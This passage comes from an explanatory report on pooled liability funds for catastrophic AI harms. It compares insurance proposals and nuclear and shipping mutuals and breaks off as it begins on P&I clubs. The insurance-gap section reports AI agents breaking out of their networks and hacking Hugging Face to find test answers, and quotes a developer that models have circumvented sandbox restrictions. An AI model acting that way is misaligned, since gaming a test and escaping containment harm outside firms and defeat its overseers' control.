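# Governance of Pooled Liability Funds for Catastrophic Harms from AI

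## What is a pooled liability fund, and why is one proposed for AI?

A pooled liability fund is money that several firms commit jointly to pay for large harms that any one of them causes to other people. It is meant to compensate the injured even when the responsible firm cannot pay. For AI, the firms would be the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. A shared fund would be an unusual arrangement for these companies, which compete for the same customers, engineers and computer chips, but other industries have similar arrangements. Shipowners have insured one another through mutual clubs since 1855, and the operators of American nuclear plants help pay for a reactor accident at any of their plants. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, by Afroze, proposes adapting the shipowners'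 model to AI. Funds have been proposed for AI, but as of late November 2026 there is no sign of one in operation.

### From injury to payment

An injured person has to establish that a firm is legally responsible, and then has to find the money.

Courts decide whether a firm is liable for harm under one of two rules. Under negligence, the claimant must prove that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant need only prove that the firm's product or activity caused the harm, however careful the firm was. Strict liability applies mostly to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The choice matters for AI because carelessness would be hard to prove when most of the evidence is in the developer's own records and there is little agreement on what a careful developer does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*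 (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, lists strict liability for certain catastrophic harms as one option. Insurers could then focus more on how dangerous the technology is and less on whether a claim would succeed in court.

Business customers have often signed away part of this protection. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and other developers offer comparable terms. These limits don't bind people who never signed a contract with the developer. If a model brings down a hospital's network, the patients can in principle sue for everything they lost, and such claims could ruin a developer.

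When a court awards damages against a firm, the firm's liability insurer normally pays first, up to the policy limit, and the firm owes the rest. If the firm cannot pay, it goes bankrupt. Lenders who hold security are paid first, and the claimants share what remains with the other creditors. A firm that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, even if it is rich by ordinary standards.

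Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets that a court could reach and a liability insurance policy with a $1 billion limit. One of its models causes an accident that does $100 billion of harm to strangers, and a court holds the developer liable for all of it. The claimants can collect at most $21 billion, or 21 cents on the dollar, which leaves them with at least $79 billion in uncompensated losses.

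The developer also has less reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than its own $20 billion. Suppose it could cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent by spending $500 million a year. The public would gain 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is twice the cost. The developer would gain only 1 percent of its $20 billion, or $200 million a year, rising to $210 million if its insurer passed on all of its own saving through a lower premium. Either way, the developer would spend more on the safety measure than it gained.

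### The fund and its neighbors

Now suppose the developer's rivals have committed $50 billion to a common fund. The claimants collect $71 billion instead of $21 billion. It is less certain whether the fund would make developers more careful. A careless member still risks only its own $20 billion, and if every member pays in equally, its competitors cover part of the bill. But those competitors could now lose $50 billion because of its conduct, and Trout and colleagues expect shared liability to encourage an industry to police itself.

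A member is a developer that pays into the fund and whose liabilities the fund covers. A claimant is a person, firm or public body that seeks compensation from the fund. Trustees control the fund's money and decisions and have a legal duty to act for its beneficiaries. The trigger is the event or level of harm that allows the fund to pay. Recourse is the fund's right to recover from the responsible firm what it has paid to claimants.

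Several other arrangements resemble a pooled fund. The table runs each of them through the $100 billion accident.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | What happens after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability insurance | An outside insurer, in return for a premium | The insurer pays $1 billion and stops at its limit |
| Captive with a single owner | The developer itself | The developer's own money reaches claimants by another route; the total hardly changes |
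| Tax-funded scheme | Taxpayers | The injured receive what the legislature votes; the developer's rivals pay nothing extra |
| Public wealth fund that shares AI profits | Developers' profits or shares | Every resident receives the same dividend, injured or not |
| Pooled liability fund | Several developers jointly | Members' money pays claimants beyond the responsible firm's means, until the fund runs out |

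A captive is an insurer that one firm, or a group of firms, owns and uses to cover its owners' risks. CSIS treats a single-owner captive as a partition within the owner's balance sheet, although a captive can pass some of its risk on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. When rival developers own a captive together, by contrast, each owner's money helps cover the others' accidents. The industry mutual that Trout and colleagues sketch is a group captive of this kind. A pooled fund may therefore take the legal form of a mutual insurer, which is owned by the firms it insures. This matters for governance because a mutual answers to its policyholders, who are the developers and not the people injured.

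Taxpayers are exposed to the losses from an AI catastrophe even if no legislature creates a compensation scheme. A government cannot credibly promise in advance to refuse relief after a disaster, so, as Trout and colleagues argue, it is already the de facto insurer of last resort. Developers that expect a rescue have less reason to prevent the disaster, an effect economists call moral hazard. A pooled fund would use the industry's money before the public's. The government could then set the terms in advance for a backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what the fund and private insurance can cover.

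### The insurance gap in late 2026

AI developers had faced lawsuits before 2026, and RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that American litigation over AI concentrated on intellectual property. Incidents that summer raised the possibility of another kind of claim. On July 21, OpenAI said that its agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a test and broke out of their own networks through previously unknown software flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic has since disclosed that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The reported harm was far from catastrophic,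 but a lawyer could draft a claim from the Hugging Face case because it had an identifiable developer, an outside firm with a grievance and no human intruder to blame.

Insurers sell only small amounts of cover for AI. Specialist insurers offer each policyholder at most $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS. The German reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to a spokesman cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The largest developers have somewhat more cover. OpenAI had about $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. That figure is a year old and the cover may have grown since, but $300 million would pay for 0.3 percent of a $100 billion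 loss.

Most of the people who describe this shortage sell or arrange insurance. George Lewin-Smith, who told the Journal that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", runs Testudo, an AI insurer. Kevin Kalinich, who has said that the industry lacks the capacity for frontier developers, works for Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy. Munich Re's figure is credible because it describes the company's own product. Developers have an interest too, since a public backstop would relieve them of risk and reports that private cover is unavailable strengthen the case for one. CSIS and RAND, which sell no insurance, reach similar conclusions. RAND found a mismatch between firms' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market, and identified five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of policy.

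More premium would not automatically lead insurers to offer more cover, because of accumulation, the risk that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the total will very rarely pass $200 million. If instead all 1,000 policyholders run the same AI model, and a single defect would injure customers of all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer faces a $10 billion bill about once a century and must hold enough capital to pay it. The real market is close to this example, as Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments.

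A fund with half a dozen members cannot average out such losses either, because the group is too small and its members' models may share the same flaws. It can only make more money available for each claim, perhaps partly through a retrospective call, which requires members to pay more after a loss.

Insurers are also starting to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published six forms that let an insurer exclude generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. It applies to commercial general liability cover, which most businesses hold against claims by outsiders. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports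 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Those 2,369 span several kinds of policy, though Bloomberg Law misreports the figure as the number that insurers had filed for general liability policies. Neither total is the number of insurers, since a company that files one form in thirty states presumably appears thirty times.

Trades Coverage, which did the count, is a licensed insurance seller and benefits from worry about gaps in coverage. The exclusions also apply to builders and other businesses that use AI, so they reveal little about the developers' own policies. They affect the case for a pooled fund indirectly, because an injured person has more reason to pursue the developer when the user's insurer refuses to pay.

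The usual figure for the loss a fund should expect is $100 billion in direct damages. It comes from Trout and colleagues, in a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and they assume it as a worst case rather than deriving it from a model. They also claim that such a disaster could erase several trillion dollars of economic output, largely by analogy with cyberattacks and with the withdrawal of terrorism insurance after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, rightly calls the $100 billion a scenario, not a forecast.

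AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, and the report's many co-authors include employees of insurers, Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites complaints from some in the industry that the warnings are overblown and help to sell new policies. The complaint is partly fair, but the number is not outlandish. According to the report, the direct loss of life and property on September 11 was about $56 billion in today's money, and private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions, under strain. The case for a fund requires only a loss above that level, or above what the responsible firm and its insurer can pay.

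Anthropic made the bluntest statement from a developer in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* dates the prospectus to a Monday in late October 2026. It warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the passage reproduced by National Law Review. Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus left out, so lawyers draft these passages broadly. Nearly a third of the 335-page document concerns risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how much insurers could pay, though it is better evidence that Anthropic does not count on them.

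The same prospectus complicates the argument that AI firms are judgment-proof. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing $131 billion on hand, more than AIUC's worst case. Anthropic also seems to have already covered most of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own resources. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, says its insurance did not fully pay the settlement. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic paid $300 million of it in 2025 and still listed $1.2 billion as a liability in mid-2026.

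So the $20 billion developer in the example above doesn't represent the richest firms today. The example fits smaller developers better, though it would apply even to Anthropic if the loss were several times larger than $100 billion. A firm's cash can also shrink quickly. Thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and an accident bad enough to produce $100 billion of claims would probably drive away customers and lenders just as the claims arrived.

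### Three conflicts for a governing body

The richest developers may thus have little need for one another's money, while claimants against a financially weaker developer would need it badly. Whoever governs a fund has to manage this difference in need, along with three conflicts of interest.

Members of the fund and claimants have conflicting financial interests. Members may have to replace whatever the fund pays out, so they benefit from a trigger that is hard to meet, a demanding standard of proof and a slow procedure. They also hold most of the evidence about what their models did. But if claimants who accept payment give up the right to sue, members may prefer fast, low settlements, and the injured may receive less than a court would have awarded.

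Members also have conflicting interests. A developer that spends heavily on safety will object to paying the same as one that does not. After an accident, the other members will want the fund to recover its payout from the responsible firm, perhaps even if that ruins it, while that firm will want the cost spread as widely as possible. Settling either dispute fairly requires someone to look closely at how a member trains and tests its models, and that information would be valuable to a rival. An executive judging a competitor's accident would have reason to be harsh, because a harsh decision would reduce what the executive's own company pays and weaken a competitor.

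Early and later claimants compete for the same money. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion and receives claims for $8 billion in the first year. Another $12 billion in claims follows over the next decade, because some illnesses take years to appear and thieves go on using stolen data for years. If the trustees pay the early claims in full, $2 billion remains and later claimants receive about 17 cents on the dollar. Pro rata payment, which pays the same percentage of every valid claim, would give everyone 50 cents. But the trustees must choose the percentage in the first year, before anyone knows how large the later claims will be. Early claimants will press for a high percentage, and later claimants cannot press for a lower one because many of them do not yet know they are injured.

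## What funds have been proposed for AI developers, and who would control them?

Since April 2025, researchers in law and insurance have published at least four designs for AI liability funds. Anyone who sets up such a fund must decide five things before an accident: who must join, what triggers payment, where the money comes from, who governs the fund, and who decides claims. The published designs mostly cover membership and money, with much less detail on the rules for boards and claims.

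### An insurer that the developers own

The most developed proposal is an insurance company owned by the AI developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes bringing this about by legally requiring developers to buy insurance. The requirement would apply only to the few frontier developers and cover only specified catastrophes, such as chemical or biological attacks, critical infrastructure failures, and system-wide failures among widely used AI agents. Insurers usually exclude such events, but the mandate would prohibit them from doing so. Each developer would need a policy limit of about $2 billion or more, from an insurer with a strong financial rating.

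A pure captive is an insurer owned by the one company it insures. Trout would bar developers from using one to meet the insurance mandate, because the richest developers would otherwise do so and change nothing else. Google and Microsoft already own captives. A captive tends to accept whatever level of risk its parent prefers, and smaller developers without one would have to pay whatever outside insurers charged.

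Outside insurers would probably not sell enough cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a premium of roughly 6 to 10 percent of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects that insurers would not offer limits much above $500 million. The mandate would therefore require developers to buy cover that almost nobody sells. Trout sees this as an opportunity, because it would give developers a strong reason to create an insurer themselves.

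Trout offers developers a mutual insurer as an inducement and a joint underwriting association as a threat. The mutual would charge less because it returns surpluses to its members, and it could borrow engineers from them. A joint underwriting association is a pool in which several insurers together cover a risk that the ordinary market refuses. It needs approval from insurance regulators, and insurers sometimes join only when compelled. Trout's example is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants. Developers would pay higher premiums to an association than to a mutual, and he expects it to do less to prevent accidents. It would also not be a pooled liability fund in the usual sense, since the insurers' capital would back the claims and the developers would be ordinary customers.

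Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, proposes that government first signal that it does not object to developers voluntarily forming a mutual. Government would turn to a mandate and a joint underwriting company only if the developers did not form the mutual. Each member's premium would depend on its risk profile and level of activity.

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed making the mutual part of a larger structure. The mutual would be a group captive, and conventional insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money. Some of the risk could go to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. These bonds are unlikely to add much soon. They supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that there is no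 AI-specific measure to serve as the trigger. Government would absorb losses above the private layers. This is a narrower role than in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), where Trout proposed that government act as the insurer.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, emphasize the mutual's role as a private regulator that would enforce standards, organize peer review of incidents and pool safety research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor way to learn from accidents because most end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

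The mutual would do much less for the injured. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, an extra $2 billion of mandatory cover would raise what claimants collect from $21 billion to $23 billion, or 23 cents on the dollar. The low figure reflects the scope of Trout's 2025 article, which asks only whether insurance can reduce harm and deliberately sets aside its use to spread losses. He suggests that above some level of damages, further liability probably doesn't make a developer put more effort into safety. If so, a modest limit might be enough to change behavior, but claimants would need a far larger one to be compensated.

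These publications are successive versions of one proposal. Trout wrote or co-wrote all of them and works for AIUC, the AI insurer that led the July report. Dattani also works there, and Kvist co-founded the company after working at Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Trout discloses that he finished the research for his 2025 article before he joined and that AIUC did not pay for it. AIUC could still gain from rules that made audits and safety standards a condition of insurance, but it could also lose from the proposal, because a successful mutual would take the frontier developers' catastrophe business away from commercial insurers.

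### A bill to the rivals after the accident

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Developers would not have to pay anything in advance. This resembles a retrospective call, except that it would bind firms that had never agreed to insure one another. Friedman published the proposal as a law student, after a summer fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI.

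He bases his proposal on state guaranty associations, which American states generally require insurers to join as a condition of doing business. When a member becomes insolvent, the association takes over its unpaid claims, usually up to a limit per claim, and charges the cost to the surviving insurers, even though they had no part in the failure.

The comparison is limited because state regulators examine insurers' finances and can intervene before a company fails, and a typical failure is small relative to the rest of the industry. Frontier AI has only a few firms, and one accident could be large relative to all of them. Suppose the $20 billion developer has four rivals of the same size. Leaving its insurance aside, it pays $20 billion and the rivals owe the remaining $80 billion, or $20 billion each, which is everything they have. The claimants are paid in full only if all four rivals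 can sell their assets at full value just after an AI disaster, and even then nobody would be left to pay for the next accident.

Friedman would divide the cost among rival developers according to each firm's riskiness, using a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He takes the idea from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks partly according to their risk.

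The simplest trigger he considers is exhaustion, where rivals pay only once the responsible firm has nothing left. He worries, though, that this could destroy a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or deliver its staff and technology to a less careful buyer. He therefore also considers setting the trigger at a fixed sum or a percentage of the firm's capacity to pay, leaving the decision to an administrative authority, or using exhaustion with exceptions. Exceptions would be hard to police because almost any large developer could argue that its survival mattered to safety, and someone would have to judge that argument while claimants waited.

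Friedman also acknowledges that his scheme depends on the ordinary law of liability. The rivals owe nothing until a court finds a developer liable for more than it can pay. If claimants rarely win, because they cannot prove carelessness or trace an injury to a particular model, shared liability gives them no more money and gives developers little reason to worry about one another's conduct.

### Pools for routine and sector losses

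Two other designs use industry money for smaller losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, a risk pool run by the industry, and federally backed reinsurance. The pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe. The paper's precedents include crop and medical malpractice insurance, which produce claims every year. The federal tier would cover the largest losses, so in a $100 billion accident the responsible developer's rivals might contribute only a small part of the compensation, unless the government charged them for its backing.

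Afroze proposes separate pools for finance, health care and human resources, modeled on the shipowners' clubs. Members would include businesses that use AI and the vendors that supply it. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as for an organization that uses AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, or a vendor whose systems process more than 100,000 credit applications. This is meant to stop careful firms from staying out and leaving the pool with the riskiest ones. Contributions would rise with the number of people affected and fall with good safety practice, under a formula that every member could see.

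Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. In a $100 billion accident, the pools would pay $500 million and reinsurers would have to cover $99.5 billion, far more than they now offer for AI. Dividing the pools by sector creates another gap. If someone used a general-purpose model to attack a power grid, the loss would not clearly fall under the finance, health care or human resources pool.

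These designs may still be closer to what the market could build. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers captives and similar member-owned pools the next plausible private mechanism in sectors where firms face similar AI risks. Members would keep the routine losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones. The paper rates a federal backstop highest for capacity to cover extreme losses and lowest for near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced government and insurers to agree on one. A pool that is easier to set up is therefore likely to help less with an accident whose damages exceed what the developer can pay.

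### Would rivals watch one another?

Friedman expects developers who must pay for one another's accidents to work harder at preventing them. But sharing losses could also have the opposite effect, because a developer whose rivals will pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them.

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Developers might all prefer to slow down and put safety first, but each cuts corners because it cannot trust the others to hold back. Shared liability would give each developer a financial interest in the others' precautions, and developers understand the technology better than regulators do. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools that detect and restrain dangerous behavior by AI systems. A developer earns little from such a tool today because rivals can copy it after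 release. If the developer had to pay part of the cost of rivals' accidents, giving the tool away would reduce its own expected losses.

Acting alone, the $20 billion developer would save only $200 million a year from a precaution that costs $500 million. If its four rivals owed the other $80 billion in equal shares, the precaution would also save each of them $200 million a year, bringing the five firms' total savings to $1 billion. The rivals would therefore have good reason to demand the precaution, or even to help pay for it.

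Whether sharing makes the developer more careless depends on when its rivals must start paying. If they pay only after the developer has lost everything, it still has $20 billion at stake. If they start paying once damages pass $10 billion, it has only $10 billion at stake, and the precaution saves it $100 million a year instead of $200 million. Friedman accepts that a lower threshold would need other safeguards. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to the responsible firm, and restricting that firm's access to government grants and to legal protections for firms that follow approved practices.

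He also points out that developers can already be careless at others' expense, because the public bears the losses that a judgment-proof developer can't pay. Shared liability would move those losses to the developer's competitors, who could object and would have more reason to the more reckless they thought the developer had become.

This answers the worry about the responsible firm, at least under an exhaustion trigger, but it doesn't establish that rivals would monitor that firm. In the example, the developer would need another $300 million a year before the precaution paid for itself. No single rival would contribute that much to save $200 million, and each would rather leave the cost to the other three. Trout finds the same problem in the industry's shared reputation. A disaster at one developer could set back all of them, as Three Mile Island set back nuclear power, yet he argues that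 each still prefers to benefit from the others' spending on safety. By his account, the large exposure developers already share has not been enough to prevent this free-riding.

A rival would also need some way to act on what it saw. It has no right to inspect a competitor's models, and a demand that the competitor delay a release would look suspicious because the delay would also help the rival's own sales. A mutual can inspect its members, charge riskier ones more, make cover conditional on better practices, and refuse a claim from a member that broke the terms. Under Friedman's scheme, shared liability would give developers a reason to monitor one another. He suggests they might respond by forming mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done even though they compete and could buy insurance elsewhere.

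History gives some support for this combination. In Trout's survey of the research, nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. He attributes this to peer pressure, better information about members' risks, and policyholders owning the insurer and sharing in its savings. He expects the worst results from public compensation funds such as the American oil spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax per barrel, so that a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. But he bases that expectation on theory and common sense. The mutuals' record may also partly reflect careful firms choosing to form them, whereas a compulsory mutual for AI would have to admit careless developers as well.

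Based on the record of cyber insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price the safety of individual AI developers well enough to change their behavior. Trout concedes much of this, but replies that even crude premiums based on a company's size and the scale of its operations would discourage excessive activity, and that an insurer can also require certain safeguards. Friedman's formula has a similar limitation. It uses computing power, model size and revenue, so a careful firm and a careless one of the same size would owe the same share.

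A less obvious danger is that rivals would cooperate to keep standards low. In negligence cases, courts in practice often compare a firm's conduct with what is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers every frontier developer could therefore limit its payouts by keeping the normal standard low, since a higher one would expose members that failed to meet it to liability. Trout raises this problem for monopoly liability insurers in general and prefers strict liability, under which developers owe damages whatever their competitors do.

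Shared liability alone would therefore probably compensate more people without preventing many accidents. It is more likely to prevent them if some body can inspect developers and charge careless ones more, so it matters who controls that body.

### Who would sit on the board and decide claims?

Developers would control a mutual collectively. Trout considers it independent enough to restrain developers because no single policyholder would control its board, and Trout and colleagues also stress its independence from any single member. This independence would help protect developers from one another but would do little for claimants, because every member's interests conflict with theirs over the size of payouts.

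A liability insurer normally hires the lawyers who defend its policyholder and has a large say in whether to settle. Unless the law provided otherwise, a person suing one frontier developer would therefore be up against a mutual insurer owned by all of them. Trout's proposed mandate reserves no board seats for outsiders and describes no separate procedure for claims. The July report discusses the mutual in a single paragraph that covers neither subject, and leaves a full treatment to a future paper. A joint underwriting association would instead put insurers in charge. They are not competing to develop AI, but they would be paying the claims and would have the usual reasons to resist them.

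Friedman would have the courts, rather than the developer's rivals, decide who is liable. He names no governing body in either of his two articles, although he refers readers to a longer paper for the rules on membership and triggers. Someone would still have to calculate each firm's share, collect it and distribute the money. If the trigger were discretionary, an administrative authority would also decide when the rivals had to pay.

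Stetler would have the industry administer the risk pool, and he considers which existing federal agency could house the scheme.

Afroze gives the fullest account of governance. Vendors and businesses that use AI would elect the board of each pool from among themselves. The board would set the contribution formula and safety requirements and define which risks the pool covered. Professional managers would run the pool day to day and decide claims. Claimants would apply to the pool instead of suing, would not have to prove fault, and in some cases would receive fixed sums from a published schedule. The pool could then seek reimbursement from a member that had been negligent or had broken the rules.

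Claimants could gain a great deal from this, especially those who could not afford a lawsuit. But the managers deciding their claims would answer to a board of potential defendants, which would also have defined what counted as a valid claim. Afroze suggests that insurance regulators approve contributions, monitor solvency, review safety standards and investigate complaints from members. She gives claimants no seat on the board and no appeal if the managers reject their claims.

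| Proposal | Who must join | Trigger | Source of money | Who governs | Who decides claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate, met through a mutual | Frontier developers must insure; the mutual is encouraged | Liability for specified catastrophes | Members' premiums | The mutual's board; no rules for appointing it | No special procedure; by default the mutual and the courts |
| Trout's fallback, a joint underwriting association | Frontier developers as customers; insurers as participants, by compulsion if necessary | The same | Premiums and insurers' capital | Insurers, with regulators' approval | No special procedure; by default the insurers and the courts |
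| Group captive of Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers; no rule on compulsion | Catastrophic risk, without a defined threshold | Members, with reinsurers, investors and government as possible further layers | The members, with none in sole control | Not specified |
| Friedman's shared residual liability | Frontier developers, by law | Damages beyond the responsible firm's means, or another set threshold | Rivals' payments after the accident, in proportion to risk | No body named in his two articles | Courts decide liability; no body named to distribute the money |
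| Stetler's three tiers | Frontier developers must carry private insurance | Recurring, non-catastrophic losses for the pool; extreme losses for federal reinsurance | Private insurers, the industry pool and federal backing | The industry for the pool; a federal agency for the public role | By default insurers and courts in the first tier |
| Afroze's sector pools | Vendors and users of AI above set thresholds | Harm from an AI failure that meets the pool's criteria, without proof of fault | Members' contributions, sharing between pools, and reinsurance | A board that members elect, under insurance regulators | The pool's professional managers |

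## What happens when the paying firms run the pool?

Several of the AI proposals borrow from two older pools that the paying firms run themselves. American nuclear utilities own the company that insures their plants, and shipowners own the clubs that cover their liabilities to others. Both have lasted for decades. Their rules show how firms can police one another and how little a member-run pool may owe to outsiders.

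### Nuclear insurance tied to inspections

The owners of American nuclear plants set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980, the year after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Electric Elects Ripsom CEO* (2006) describes it as a Bermuda mutual that operates from Delaware under a captive insurer's license. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), NEIL insures essentially all the property of the country's nuclear utilities.

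A utility becomes a member of NEIL by buying a policy. Executives of member utilities sit on the board, and a permanent staff runs the company. David Ripsom, a lawyer who became chief executive in 2006, had joined NEIL's management twelve years earlier. The company's bylaws set how members vote. Mutuals generally have a choice about this. For example, Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 24-A, §3363. Voting Rights of Members*, which does not govern NEIL, gives each member one vote unless the bylaws set another reasonable basis and the state's insurance superintendent approves it.

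The board's powers are easier to see, because plant operators file their policies with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2002) contains the policies for a two-reactor plant in Texas. The operator paid NEIL a premium of $1.3 million for the first $500 million of cover. If NEIL's losses required it, the board alone could decide to make a retrospective call of up to five times that premium, or $6.6 million. A member had 20 business days to pay, and if one member defaulted, the board could bill the others again, up to each one's maximum. The board could make these calls for up to six years after the policy year ended, even if the member had canceled its policy.

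Over the following decade the possible calls grew. In STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2014), the same plant's premium is $3.3 million and the multiple is ten, for a maximum call of $32.5 million. The rating agency AM Best (2025) reports that NEIL has never made a call, and that members must hold an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral. NEIL has good reason to require this, since it can collect a call only if its members are able to pay.

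NEIL also relies on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), another body that the utilities created after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to examine each plant, and it grades plants from one (the best) to five. It cannot fine anyone, and it keeps its reports private. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh criticism from peers and the personal involvement of top executives from every nuclear station.

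Under the 2001 policy in the Texas filing, a plant that fell into INPO's bottom category had to tell NEIL within seven days and pay an extra premium. The policy ended automatically only if INPO suspended or expelled the operator and NEIL did not learn of it within five business days. An operator that reported its expulsion promptly kept its cover, though NEIL's board could cancel any policy on 60 days' notice.

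NEIL's inspectors had a faster remedy. They could ask an operator to shut down a dangerous machine, or to correct failures in staff qualifications, operations or maintenance. If the operator refused, NEIL's representative could give written notice immediately suspending cover for any damage the refusal caused. NEIL could suspend cover more broadly if the NRC ordered a reactor shut down. In both cases the member still owed its share of calls for other members' losses.

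NEIL can use these powers before an accident because they don't depend on a lawsuit or proof of negligence. They also give NEIL influence over reactor operators, because federal rules require operators to insure their plants. By 2013 the policy had a separate clause on complying with NEIL's loss control standards. AM Best reported in 2026 that NEIL's prevention staff could draw on a panel of nuclear engineers, some employed and some under contract.

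### NEIL mostly pays its own members

NEIL's policies pay a utility for its damaged plant, for cleaning up the site and, under separate coverage, for the electricity it cannot produce during a long shutdown. The 2001 policy excludes damages the utility owes for bodily injury or harm to other people's property, so a farmer downwind of the plant has no claim on NEIL. Separate liability insurance and the system Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act deal with the public's claims. According to an NRC report to Congress, securing money for those claims has been a concern since the industry began.

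The policy does give the public some indirect protection. It pays for whatever the law requires the operator to do to protect public health after an accident, and once those costs pass $100 million, it normally pays them before repairs to the plant. If making the site safe cost $300 million and repairs cost another $400 million, the $500 million primary policy would pay the full $300 million first and leave $200 million for repairs. The plant's excess policies would be available for the rest. A liability fund could similarly pay the injured before covering a member's own losses.

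Other parts of the policy would be harmful if a liability fund copied them. NEIL and its members describe their relationship as "cooperative rather than adversarial," and they agree to try mediation, review by senior peers or other voluntary steps before binding arbitration in New York. The utility and NEIL each name one arbitrator, and those two choose a third, unless the parties agree on a single arbitrator. Members also give up the usual rule that courts read unclear insurance wording against the insurer that wrote it.

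This is reasonable between a utility and a company it partly owns. The utilities' representatives wrote the wording, and a member whose claim NEIL refuses this year may benefit next year when NEIL refuses another member's. A person injured by an AI system, however, would probably claim only once, would own no part of the fund and would not have helped write its rules.

NEIL also waives its right to recover payouts from the plant's owners and from the firms that designed, built or supplied it. The waiver avoids disputes among companies that constantly work together. In an AI fund, the same waiver would prevent the fund from recovering payouts from a careless member, so careful members would have to absorb the cost.

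Nuclear operators can also run a mutual that covers harm to outsiders, as European Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Industry (ELINI) does in Brussels. ELINI and two partner mutuals could together offer a member up to €300 million in cover, according to ELINI's *Annual Report 2025*. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records net premiums of between €8 million and €14 million each year from 2019 to 2023, and less than €350,000 a year for claims. Its members have therefore not recently had to choose between keeping their own money and compensating a large number of injured people nearby.

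### Shipowners who insure one another

Protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs have faced that choice many times. They cover shipowners' liabilities for injured sailors and passengers, lost cargo, oil spills, collisions and wreck removal. The twelve clubs in the International Group together insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

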